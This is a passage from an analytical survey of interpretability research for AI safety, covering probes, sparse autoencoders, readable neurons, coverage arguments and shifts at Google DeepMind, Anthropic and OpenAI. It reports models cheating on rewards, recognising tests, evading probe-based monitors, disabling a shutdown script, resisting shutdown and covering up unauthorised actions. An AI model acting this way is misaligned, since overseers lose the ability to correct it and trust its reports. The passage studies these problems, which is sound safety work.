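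On harmful requests, the method beat ordinary preference training when there were few examples, and the two were about equal with 5,000 pairs of replies. But the probes specified only what to avoid, while preference training also shows a model what a good answer looks like. The models trained with probes almost never refused, and instead avoided harmful answers in odd ways. Asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Many other replies were broken text, especially from the smaller Mistral model.

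New linear probes trained on the finished models could still detect dishonesty and harmfulness almost as well as before. This is the best evidence so far that training on a reading needn't destroy it. However, the main test used prepared examples of honest and dishonest answers, so it shows that the model still represents the difference when it is given such answers. A developer would mostly want to catch lies that the trained model itself tells. Refitting the probes many times could also gradually make a trait harder to detect with any simple probe, which a short experiment might not reveal.

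Other results are mixed. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), Taufeeque and colleagues found that a refitted probe could still distinguish cheating from honest code after reinforcement learning, but that refitted probes for deception in general did much worse. The second result is a bad sign for audits, which often have to look for unknown kinds of deception.

The remaining answer is to prefer indirect uses of the probe, such as screening training data. A fixed set of examples can't adapt to the filter that selects it, so screening data in advance creates little pressure to evade the probe. Screening is less safe in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own examples. Wong and colleagues tested this kind of screening on Qwen3-4B, a small model that learned to cheat in three tasks. Discarding the flagged replies, without penalising the model for them, left the probe's readings intact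 but didn't always stop the cheating.

They also compared probes with judges, which were language models that assessed only the text. In a medical task where the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the best set-up with a probe reduced this behaviour by 22 percentage points, and the best with a judge by 23. In a task where it could earn reward by inventing details for biographies, the probe reduced this by 9 points and the judge by 86. The judges were much larger models and would cost more to run, so a probe might be the better choice where the two perform equally well.

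Wong and colleagues also reduced cheating without a monitor by replacing some of the hardest programming problems with easier ones. The share of training runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%, probably because the model could earn more of its reward by solving the problems.

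## Whether understanding can show that no hidden danger remains

A method can be good enough to prove that a model is dangerous but nowhere near good enough to prove that it is safe. An auditor can prove danger by following one good lead, but proving safety requires coverage, meaning that the search would have found any serious flaw.

Suppose a model has 20 separate mechanisms that could cause serious harm, and a weak method has a 10% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds at least one is

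1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Now suppose a much better method has a 95% chance of covering each of 20 mechanisms that a model might have. The chance that it covers all of them is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

To have a 95% chance of covering all 20, it would need to cover each one with a probability of about 99.7%.

The 36% figure understates how useful the better method is, because most of the 20 mechanisms probably aren't in the model. If each has a 1% chance of existing, the model has an 18% chance of containing at least one. A search that finds nothing lowers that chance to about 1% if its coverage is 95%, but only to 9.6% if its coverage is 50%. So a developer's confidence should depend mostly on coverage, which developers can only guess at from tests with planted flaws.

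The tool's misses may not be independent either. If it can't read some part of the model, it will miss every mechanism there. The problem would be worse if the model had learned to evade the tool, because the tool might then cover nearly all of the harmless mechanisms but few of the dangerous ones.

### Listing every feature

The most direct way to check the whole model is to break its activations into features, label every feature, and look through the complete list for anything dangerous, such as a feature for deceiving users. If researchers found one, they could study when it becomes active. If they found none, they would have an argument about the whole model, including its behaviour in situations nobody had tested. Researchers sometimes call this plan enumerative safety.

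Superposition seemed to be the main obstacle. If a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, nobody can list the concepts by going through the neurons one at a time. Olah (2023) therefore described resolving superposition as the foundation for the field's larger goals in *Interpretability Dreams*. SAEs were the leading attempt to resolve it.

Even a complete and correct list of a model's features might not reveal the danger, because the danger could lie in a combination of harmless features. A model needs to represent passwords, unfinished tasks and whether anyone is watching. None of these is a warning sign, but a model that uses someone else's password to finish a task while nobody is watching is a problem. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs, and a dangerous behaviour might involve more than two features. Researchers could skip most pairs because they never interact,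 but they would have to trace the model's circuits as well as list its features to find out which pairs do. Claflin proposes in *Feature Integration Spaces* that networks encode how features combine in the same activations that encode the features themselves. If so, a method that looks only for separate features would miss part of what the model represents.

The labels can also be wrong or incomplete. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated label, based on the passages that activate the neuron, leaves out this effect and doesn't mention John. Someone searching a catalogue for "deception" could similarly miss a feature that contributes to deception but responds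 to something else.

Finally, the list leaves out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. One way to measure this is to replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that the best SAEs of the time usually made a model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. That estimate was for one SAE at one layer, but tracing circuits takes several SAEs.

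Papers often understated the damage by reporting it as a simple difference in loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in a model take far more computation than the early ones. Bushnaq also pointed out that an SAE might capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit. A small rise in loss is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has captured all the features. Nanda replied that this seemed true, but that it is hard to convert loss into computation accurately and that SAEs could still be useful.

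SAEs have changed since 2024, and newer tools describe activations in other ways, but the natural language autoencoders in Anthropic's audits still left 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Some of that may be noise, but any dangerous concept the tool can't describe will also be in the unexplained part.

### The case for a brain scan

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a less demanding goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wants a "brain scan" for models that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems they found, and scan it again, as doctors use MRIs before and after treatment.

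Deception is hard to detect from a model's behaviour. Amodei compares testing a model for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists, which might reveal something but is unreliable. The same difficulty prolongs the debate about AI risk, because nobody has caught a model having deceitful or power-hungry thoughts in a truly realistic setting. Some people find the theoretical case convincing, while others find it laughable. A reliable scan of a model's mechanisms could help settle this debate and protect users.

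Amodei's evidence that such a scan is possible was encouraging but limited. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the researchers had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's concepts. Several teams had found a planted flaw, some using interpretability tools. Amodei admitted that a gap remained between knowing a model's features and reducing risk. He thought it was too early for governments to mandate scans because it wasn't clear what a law should require of companies.

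Amodei still bet strongly that a reliable scan would exist within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's nearer goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei worried most that very powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before the tools were ready, and he wanted more research funding and tighter export controls on chips to gain time.

That nearer goal looks out of reach. In the tests with planted flaws, the best white-box tools sometimes found some of the flaws, and they didn't help predict natural behaviours. Anthropic's interpretability team no longer has the complete decomposition of models as its main long-term programme. Amodei's longer bet runs until at least 2030, so it's too early to say he lost it.

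A scan that met the 2027 goal of detecting most problems would be a very good way to find flaws, but it wouldn't show that a model was safe, because it could still miss some. Like any training on internal readings, the plan to scan, treat and scan again may also leave behind the flaws that the scan can't detect.

### Doubts about reliability

Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards, but argued against this in 2025. The belief depends on the idea that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. Nanda accepts that black-box methods, which test only behaviour, have deep flaws, but thinks it is a mistake to hold them to a standard of rigour that interpretability can't meet either.

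Some of Nanda's reasons concern current tools, which miss some features and misinterpret others. Other reasons concern problems that would be hard to fix with any tool. Researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing, so they have to judge their explanations by rough proxies. Models also seem to contain a long tail of half-learned habits and special cases alongside their cleaner mechanisms, though Nanda guesses that deception would be among the cleaner ones. Nobody knows whether someone would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before declaring it free of deception. Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thinks that failing to find misalignment is only weak evidence that there is none.

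Black-box methods have equally serious problems, since models can often recognise a test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it's hard to tell whether training made it safer or just taught it to do well on the benchmark. Interpretability is unreliable, but that isn't a reason to rely on behaviour alone.

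Nanda recommends using several imperfect methods together. Suppose a monitor that reads text misses 10% of a model's bad behaviour, and a white-box monitor misses 50%. If their misses are independent, only 5% of the bad behaviour gets past both, so adding the worse monitor halves the number of misses. Nanda tentatively suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. To cut the miss rate from 10% to 0.1%, a developer would need to add seven such white-box monitors, all independent. It would be hard to find seven methods with no blind spots in common.

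Human researchers may never make interpretability reliable, but Nanda makes a major exception for very large numbers of AI researchers, whose results Nanda doesn't feel able to predict. These AIs could, for example, inspect every feature in an SAE, although Nanda would probably give them other safety work first.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott were more dismissive in the same year. They argued that language models are complex systems, like the weather or a society, whose behaviour comes from a huge number of small interactions, so an explanation short enough for a person to follow would leave out too much that matters. They also said that interpretability methods had repeatedly attracted excitement and then disappointed. They preferred to study models from the top down, starting with broad patterns in the activations.

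The argument from complexity works better against proofs of safety than against interpretability in general. A probe can give useful warnings even if its builders ignore most of a model's details. Showing that no danger remains requires knowing that the ignored details are harmless, which is much harder in a complex system. The track record is a good reason to doubt promises about the next method, but it can't show that no method will work. The record has also improved slightly since then, because companies now use probes as safeguards, though probes are closer to the top-down approach.

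### Small circuits, explained completely

Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from reverse-engineering to proxy tasks in late 2025. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, responded to that kind of shift in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He wants the field to keep trying to understand neural networks fully.

The first of Gao's two reasons is that it's much easier to find out what has gone wrong in a system when you can see how it works. Programmers sometimes debug a program by printing a few values at a time, which can take many experiments and give a misleading picture. When they switch to a proper debugger, they often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong. Seeing how a model works would be most valuable when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example that the model is scheming or that it is just well behaved.

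The other reason to seek deep understanding is that future models will probably be very different from current ones. If nobody knows why a safety method seems to work, nobody can tell when it will stop working. People who understand why it works have a better chance of noticing that a new model breaks its assumptions. This seems to be the best argument for deep understanding, because a benchmark on today's models can't easily measure this benefit.

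A common complaint about such ambitious research is that nobody can tell whether it is making progress. Gao proposes two kinds of test:

- To test a feature, researchers write an explanation of when it is active, use only that explanation to predict its activations, and put the predictions into the model in place of the real values. If the explanation is good, the model should perform as well as before.
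- To test a circuit, they replace the activations that the explanation treats as irrelevant with values from other inputs. If the model's behaviour changes, the explanation has left something out.

These tests are relevant to coverage because an explanation loses marks for what it omits. Gao reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao wants researchers to value stricter tests more, because otherwise nobody will want to publish a result that is more rigorous but looks no more impressive.

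Researchers have made progress on small problems. In 2022 they explained how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit they found used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and the researchers didn't try to explain the MLPs. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, by training new models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each part connects to only a few others. A person can often fully understand one of these circuits in a day.

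They also test their circuits more strictly than the earlier researchers did, by replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value over all kinds of training text. The earlier work averaged only over sentences of the type under study, and such an average can supply information that the circuit is supposed to explain.

This shows that at least some behaviours of a language model have short and nearly complete explanations. It doesn't show that the same is true of commercial models, because the researchers built the sparse models to be easy to interpret. Gao accepts that the method won't scale to the most capable models, and that neurons picked at random from a sparse model are much harder to understand than those in the chosen circuits. That is a serious gap, since a hidden danger could be in the parts that nobody chose. Gao hopes that researchers can first build a fully interpretable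 equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and learn from it how to do the same for larger models, but he admits that full understanding might be impossible.

One commenter on the post argued that it is. AI models absorb a great deal of detail from the world, and no person can hold all of it. Gao might reply that a person need only answer one question at a time, such as whether the model is deceiving its users. But to be certain of the answer, the person would have to show that no structure elsewhere in the model makes it wrong, which again requires accounting for all the detail. The commenter had once hoped that good but imperfect arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of how real models behave. For example, when researchers remove one component, others sometimes take over its function. The commenter still supported most of the research, and thought it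 more likely than other approaches to apply to very different future models.

A mathematician raised another possibility in the comments. Researchers might explain a model on each of many small sets of inputs but have no single explanation that holds for all of them. Even if each explanation were correct, they would still have to show that the sets together include every input that matters.

### Whether neurons were readable all along

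The plan to list features assumes that a model's own neurons are too tangled to read. Nick Cammarata disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, but he is also criticising his own earlier work. In 2019 he and Olah found the image-recognition circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. A feature for cars seemed to spread across several unrelated dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons recovered the car from them. Cammarata now says nothing later in the network does this and, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

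Cammarata offers explanations other than superposition for why so many neurons were hard to interpret. The network they studied, InceptionV1, had design problems that overloaded its later layers, and the tools of the time made those layers look even messier. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained the network with ordinary design improvements, but the same size and training data, he found that 99% to 100% of them were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, the smallest networks should have packed unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Instead, they used broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

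Language models also seem to have become easier to interpret. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main function and about 7% have two related functions. Nobody yet understands the remaining 2% to 4%.

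Many neurons that seem to detect unrelated things developed in small steps. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who sees only the finished neuron might conclude that these patterns are unrelated.

Cammarata warns against relying too much on the 90% figure. It depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. He included a number partly because early reviewers wanted one. The figure for InceptionV1 is more convincing because he changed only the design and compared the results.

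In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Qwen model in which each token passes through only a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in those experts, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, a judge model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. When the neuron was removed, predictions of its strong activations based on the description repaired 73% of the damage that any prediction could have repaired.

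That last result is close to Gao's first kind of test, and it's impressive for a short description. The 95% is less impressive because random text is an easy comparison. A neuron for tax fraud and one for tax law would both be easy to tell from random text, but a safety team would need to know which one it had. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

The weak activations are a bigger problem for ruling out danger. Suppose the model uses some mechanism on one token in a million, and discarding the weak activations raises the loss on that token by an enormous 10 units. The average loss would rise by only 0.00001. A small rise in average loss shows that the weak activations matter little in ordinary text, but they could still matter a great deal in rare situations.

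Other researchers soon responded, and several agreed with at least part of Cammarata's case. Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. The "John" neuron looks like a mixture of concepts judging by its inputs, but it contributes only one to the output. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

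Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also doubts that neurons are in superposition, because the interference would create too much noise. But Linsefors expects something like it in the running list of activations that every layer reads and adds to, where the need for compression is much greater. If that is right, the difficulty remains for probes, SAEs and text descriptions even if neurons are readable, since most of these methods read the running list.

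Ruling out superposition as the reason some neurons respond to several things also wouldn't show that those neurons are readable. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways this can happen. For example, a model with enough dimensions for all its concepts might still store them along directions that don't line up with single neurons.

The most direct challenge is that larger models tend to need more neurons for each token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off experiment on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That number also rose with size in the three other families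 of ordinary models. The 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept is also a little misleading, because it excludes an always-active expert that they left untouched. With that expert included, their model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

These results don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately, but they do show how much there would be to read. The largest Gemma 3 has about 1.3 million neurons, or 2.7 million poles. If 2% to 4% of its poles were hard to understand, as in Qwen3-32B, roughly 50,000 to 110,000 would be left unexplained. Tigges and colleagues have AI agents that can write descriptions at scale, so the amount of reading may soon stop being the main obstacle. Someone would still have to show that the descriptions were complete and that individually harmless neurons didn't combine into something harmful.

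Readable neurons look useful for finding flaws. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that these neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they needed no training. They also helped show that most of the unlearning methods tested seemed to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it. If Cammarata is right, researchers won't have to build an imperfect copy of the model before they study it. That would improve coverage by removing the remainder that SAEs leave, but combinations and wrong labels would still be problems.

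### What an outside review relied on

Companies already have to judge how likely their models are to have undiscovered flaws. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that undiscovered severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely. It bases this claim on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad models, the way it trained its current models, and its alignment assessment. Anthropic's earlier alignment assessments have included white-box evidence. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

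METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

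METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR's conclusions didn't change while Anthropic checked it.

METR therefore didn't base its agreement on white-box evidence. A model that isn't capable of causing a catastrophe is unlikely to cause one whatever its hidden goals are, so METR could agree with Anthropic about the risk without agreeing that Anthropic had ruled those goals out. That reasoning will get weaker as models become more capable.

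## Full understanding or measured usefulness as the aim of research

The gap between knowing how a model works and making it safer has changed what interpretability researchers do, and the best-documented change is at Google DeepMind. On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that the company's interpretability team had spent the past year moving from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely to working on safety problems where it can measure its progress.

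Part of the reason was that the models had changed. Researchers had predicted for years that models would behave differently in tests, but before 2025 they had seen only minor examples, so there was little to study. Then Claude Sonnet 4.5 started recognising its safety tests, and Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed this awareness. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the same week, Nanda (2025) stresses how crude the successful method was. It used a steering vector built from a single pair of prompts. Nanda considers the field's years of ambitious reverse-engineering useless for this problem. SAEs, which the team would have expected to find better directions for such concepts, didn't beat the crude method.

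The other reason was the team's experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 on them, hoping that they could turn any activation into something a person could read. It judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active features, and new designs kept improving that score. But nobody knew what a better score meant. Perfect reconstruction would have been valuable but was never likely, and the team had no way to work out how much error a safety tool could tolerate. Nanda says that the team learned little in the first half of 2024.

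The team learned more once it tested SAEs on practical tasks. SAEs were worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests, and they also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. They were much better at finding things nobody had been looking for, such as features for whether a model knows facts about a particular person or place. The team concluded that anyone who already knows which concept to study should collect examples of it and use a simpler method. It cut back its SAE work because the method didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's investment in it.

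Complete explanations also still seemed far off. Whenever researchers made SAEs larger, they found new concepts in what the smaller ones had failed to reconstruct. The team thinks the field's successes came from studying the cleaner mechanisms in a network, and it is willing to leave the messier ones unexplained. This approach is reasonable if the goal is to find flaws, but it means giving up on showing that none remain.

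### How a proxy task is meant to close the gap

A team that starts from a finding about a model's internals has to hope that someone will find a use for it. Proxy tasks are meant to reverse this order. The researcher first chooses an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI go well, which Nanda calls a North Star, such as making future models believe that they aren't in a test. Those models don't exist yet, so the researcher picks a measurable task on a current model, such as suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it is being tested. The researcher then tries every method that might work, starting with the simplest.

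A proxy task is good only if succeeding at it would convince you that you were closer to the North Star. Reconstruction scores failed this test, because an SAE's scores could improve for months without changing anyone's mind about whether it would help catch a deceptive model.

This procedure requires two of the six steps between a true explanation and a safer model, both of which researchers often skipped. Someone has to act on the finding, and the action has to work better than a simple alternative. The procedure can't ensure that the result holds for later models, which depends on how well the researcher chose the task.

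The team prefers simple methods, and it completed one of its own investigations without examining the model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal, and had been told that it would shut down if it asked for the next problem before finishing them all. The terminal also contained a shutdown script, which the model sometimes disabled even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that what looked like self-preservation was confusion over two instructions it couldn't both follow. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

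That explanation may not cover other models. Palisade, a group that had studied shutdown resistance, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown when given the clearer instruction. The Google DeepMind team couldn't examine those models, so it could only guess that training on coding had made them treat the script as another puzzle.

An interpretability team solved a safety problem here without using knowledge of the model's mechanisms. The team acknowledges that its new approach isn't really mechanistic interpretability. The approach now includes any work that uses a model's internals or tries to understand the model by other means. Its success would therefore be good evidence that these researchers are useful, but weaker evidence that understanding mechanisms is useful.

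Proxy tasks can also test understanding directly. A researcher who thinks they know why a model does something can predict the effect of an intervention and then try it. Another such task is to look for an objective planted in a model. Researchers could also imitate a future AI whose answers are too advanced for people to judge by not reading a current model's answers and showing them only to a weaker model.

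Researchers can still follow their curiosity, within limits. They start somewhere likely to be useful, such as the transcripts from a new model's training, and explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks. Then they look for a task that shows whether they have found anything real. If they can't find one, they may extend the deadline once but should otherwise try something else.

### Anthropic keeps some basic science

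A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own shift towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons have more to do with recent models than with disappointing methods. Models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. That makes it more urgent to build monitors that read activations and to find out how well they work.

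Claude and other AI systems have also directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Someone has to find out why these incidents happened and explain it to the public, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" or what in its situation influenced its decision. Anthropic's team has put a lot of its recent effort into these investigations.

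Alongside this work, the team is continuing basic research on model cognition and on generalisation, which is how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. Lindsey says safety work increasingly needs interpretability to anticipate how training will shape future models' alignment. Investigating one incident at a time won't make that possible, which seems a good reason to keep studying generalisation.

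The remaining science of cognition is also quite different from the old programme of breaking a model into its smallest parts. According to *Jack Lindsey*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, Lindsey leads a "Model Psych" team that studies introspection, personas, representations of emotion and models' awareness of their situation. The team uses the same techniques to audit Anthropic's models, for instance to look for signs of deception. The techniques therefore have users within the company, who may notice fairly soon if one doesn't work.

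The two companies differ more in how they use tasks. Lindsey told the Google DeepMind team that he explores an interesting behaviour with every available tool until the explanation becomes clear. He finds objective tasks useful for checking the final answer but not very helpful before then, and he is wary of concentrating on them. Nanda and colleagues think this approach has worked unusually well for Lindsey's team, partly because of the team's good research judgement. They doubt that most readers could safely rely on tasks so little.

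### Goodfire inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announces that four organisations will work inside the company to assess its models and safeguards independently. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce evaluate AI systems, and Goodfire is an interpretability company.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of Goodfire's role, which differs from the others'. Goodfire will use its platform to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and to improve alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who are supposed to use them to make their models safer. Goodfire will publish what it learns as the work goes on. Apollo will instead publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, and OpenAI can't demand redactions just because a finding is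 unfavourable.

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability, but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, though it isn't necessarily a criticism, since a contractor whose findings go straight to the people running the training may change more decisions than an assessor who writes a public report. But outsiders won't learn much from this arrangement about whether the models are safe, and they shouldn't count Goodfire's presence as an independent check on OpenAI. The programme as a whole has a similar problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

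The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer about an acquisition, while staff rushed to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on reading individual neurons. So at least one large developer seems willing to pay for research closer to the ambitious programme, while Google DeepMind and Anthropic are moving away from it.

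### When the proxy stops tracking the goal

A researcher can keep improving on a proxy task long after it has stopped measuring anything important. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only models whose reasoning explicitly includes "I should lie now".

Suppose such a detector catches 95% of these open lies and 5% of the others. A benchmark contains 100 lies, of which 90 are open:

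0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 10 = 86

A later model writes down less of its reasoning, so only 10 of every 100 lies are open:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 90 = 14

The detector now misses 86 out of 100 lies but still scores 86 on the old benchmark, so the researcher's results would not show that anything had gone wrong.

The team recommends that researchers regularly challenge their own proxies by asking how a method could do well on the task without advancing the goal, and by testing on different data. Critics have pointed out that this leaves open when and how to do it, and who should. Researchers who have spent months on a task are probably not the best people to declare it obsolete. It would help if someone else kept a second task hidden from them, and if both tasks were rebuilt for each new generation of models. Even then, the second task might share the first one's flaws.

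This is a serious weakness, but research without proxy tasks has it in a worse form. A team that aims at complete understanding also measures something. With SAEs, researchers optimised reconstruction error for a long time without checking whether it tracked anything they wanted.

Another objection is that requiring every project to beat the simplest alternative may leave only the projects that teach us least. Work on internals needs access to activations and special tools, which prompting doesn't. Under this requirement, a project that reveals how a model works will still end if a well-written prompt performs better. Improving the metric gradually becomes the only progress that counts. On this view, researchers should try either to understand the model or to improve the metric, because those who try to do both tend to end up working only on the metric.

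Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are a good test of this objection because they don't fit well into either category. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the verbaliser might infer things the activation doesn't contain. An NLA is also an opaque model, so a readable description doesn't explain a mechanism. Still, NLAs have helped with some audits, though not with predicting natural behaviours, so critics overstate their case when they conclude that NLAs could fail as safety tools as well as science.

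Nanda and colleagues have a partial reply. They ask for baselines when a project offers a new method. When it offers an explanation, they ask only that it make surprising predictions that come true, which it can do without outperforming prompting on any task. But they also require the explanation to matter for safety, and they think most facts about today's models won't, because future models will be so different. In practice, this leaves little room for understanding as a separate goal.

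### Discoveries that nobody planned

The longest argument in the comments under the Google DeepMind post was about whether researchers should need a theory of impact. Richard Ngo, who had earlier compared interpretability to the study of electricity, thought that reasoning from a theory of impact steers people away from important science. He argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories, and that they would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Ngo felt that much of the AI safety field had settled for small improvements and no longer aimed to solve the problem. After Rohin Shah pushed back, Ngo clarified that he mainly meant other parts of the field, and called pragmatic interpretability more principled than those.

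One commenter replied that people who favour small improvements haven't necessarily given up. They may believe that such improvements can reduce the risk a lot, because most progress in the world has happened that way. Another commenter agreed, and thought that a major shift in understanding might reduce the risk further or might waste a lot of time.

Someone else asked whether curiosity deserved so much trust, since it had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries people. Ngo answered that AI's early researchers were trying to understand thinking, but that deep learning took off when the field put that aside to improve measurable results. He admitted that it is easy to fit history to a theory afterwards. Another commenter drew the opposite lesson from the history of science, citing Thomas Kuhn's view that a new approach wins followers by solving a few problems that people already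 consider urgent. Proxy tasks are a way of finding such problems.

Nanda and colleagues concede to Ngo that the biggest insights might come from undirected work. They want some of the field to continue with it, though they disagree among themselves about how much. Their claim is about what an additional researcher should work on. They argue that curiosity-driven work is probably already more common than it should be, since many people enter interpretability because they find it beautiful.

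Whether a two-week limit would prevent breakthroughs depends on how promising they look after two weeks. Suppose an open-ended project takes 26 weeks, and one in 50 produces something worth 200 units while the rest produce nothing. A researcher who finishes every project averages 8 units a year. If the researcher instead checks each project after two weeks and continues only if it looks promising, as 30% of the great projects and 10% of the others do, the average rises to about 14 units a year. The researcher abandons most of the great projects but has time to start many more projects.

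If great projects look no more promising than the rest, and both pass the check 10% of the time, the average falls below 5. In this example, the check is worthwhile if a great project has at least a 17% chance of passing it. The calculation also assumes that the researcher never runs out of new ideas, which is less plausible for someone attempting a new theory of intelligence than for someone browsing a model's transcripts. Neither side has much data on how early the field's best results began to look promising.

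### Science as an indirect route to safety

A finding about how models work can contribute to safety by giving someone else a better tool. A recent example is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in a paper on model cognition. A Jacobian records how much each number in a calculation's output would change if each number in its input changed slightly. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many tokens and uses the result to read out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers.

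Some tokens give very noisy Jacobians, which spoil the average. In Anthropic's October 2026 update, Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version that sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and fits a Jacobian to each cluster. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. In their preliminary tests, this version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

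Shone and Dunlap have already used the original J-lens in safety research. They combined its readouts with the passages that activate each neuron and automated descriptions to choose neurons that might work as safety tools. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

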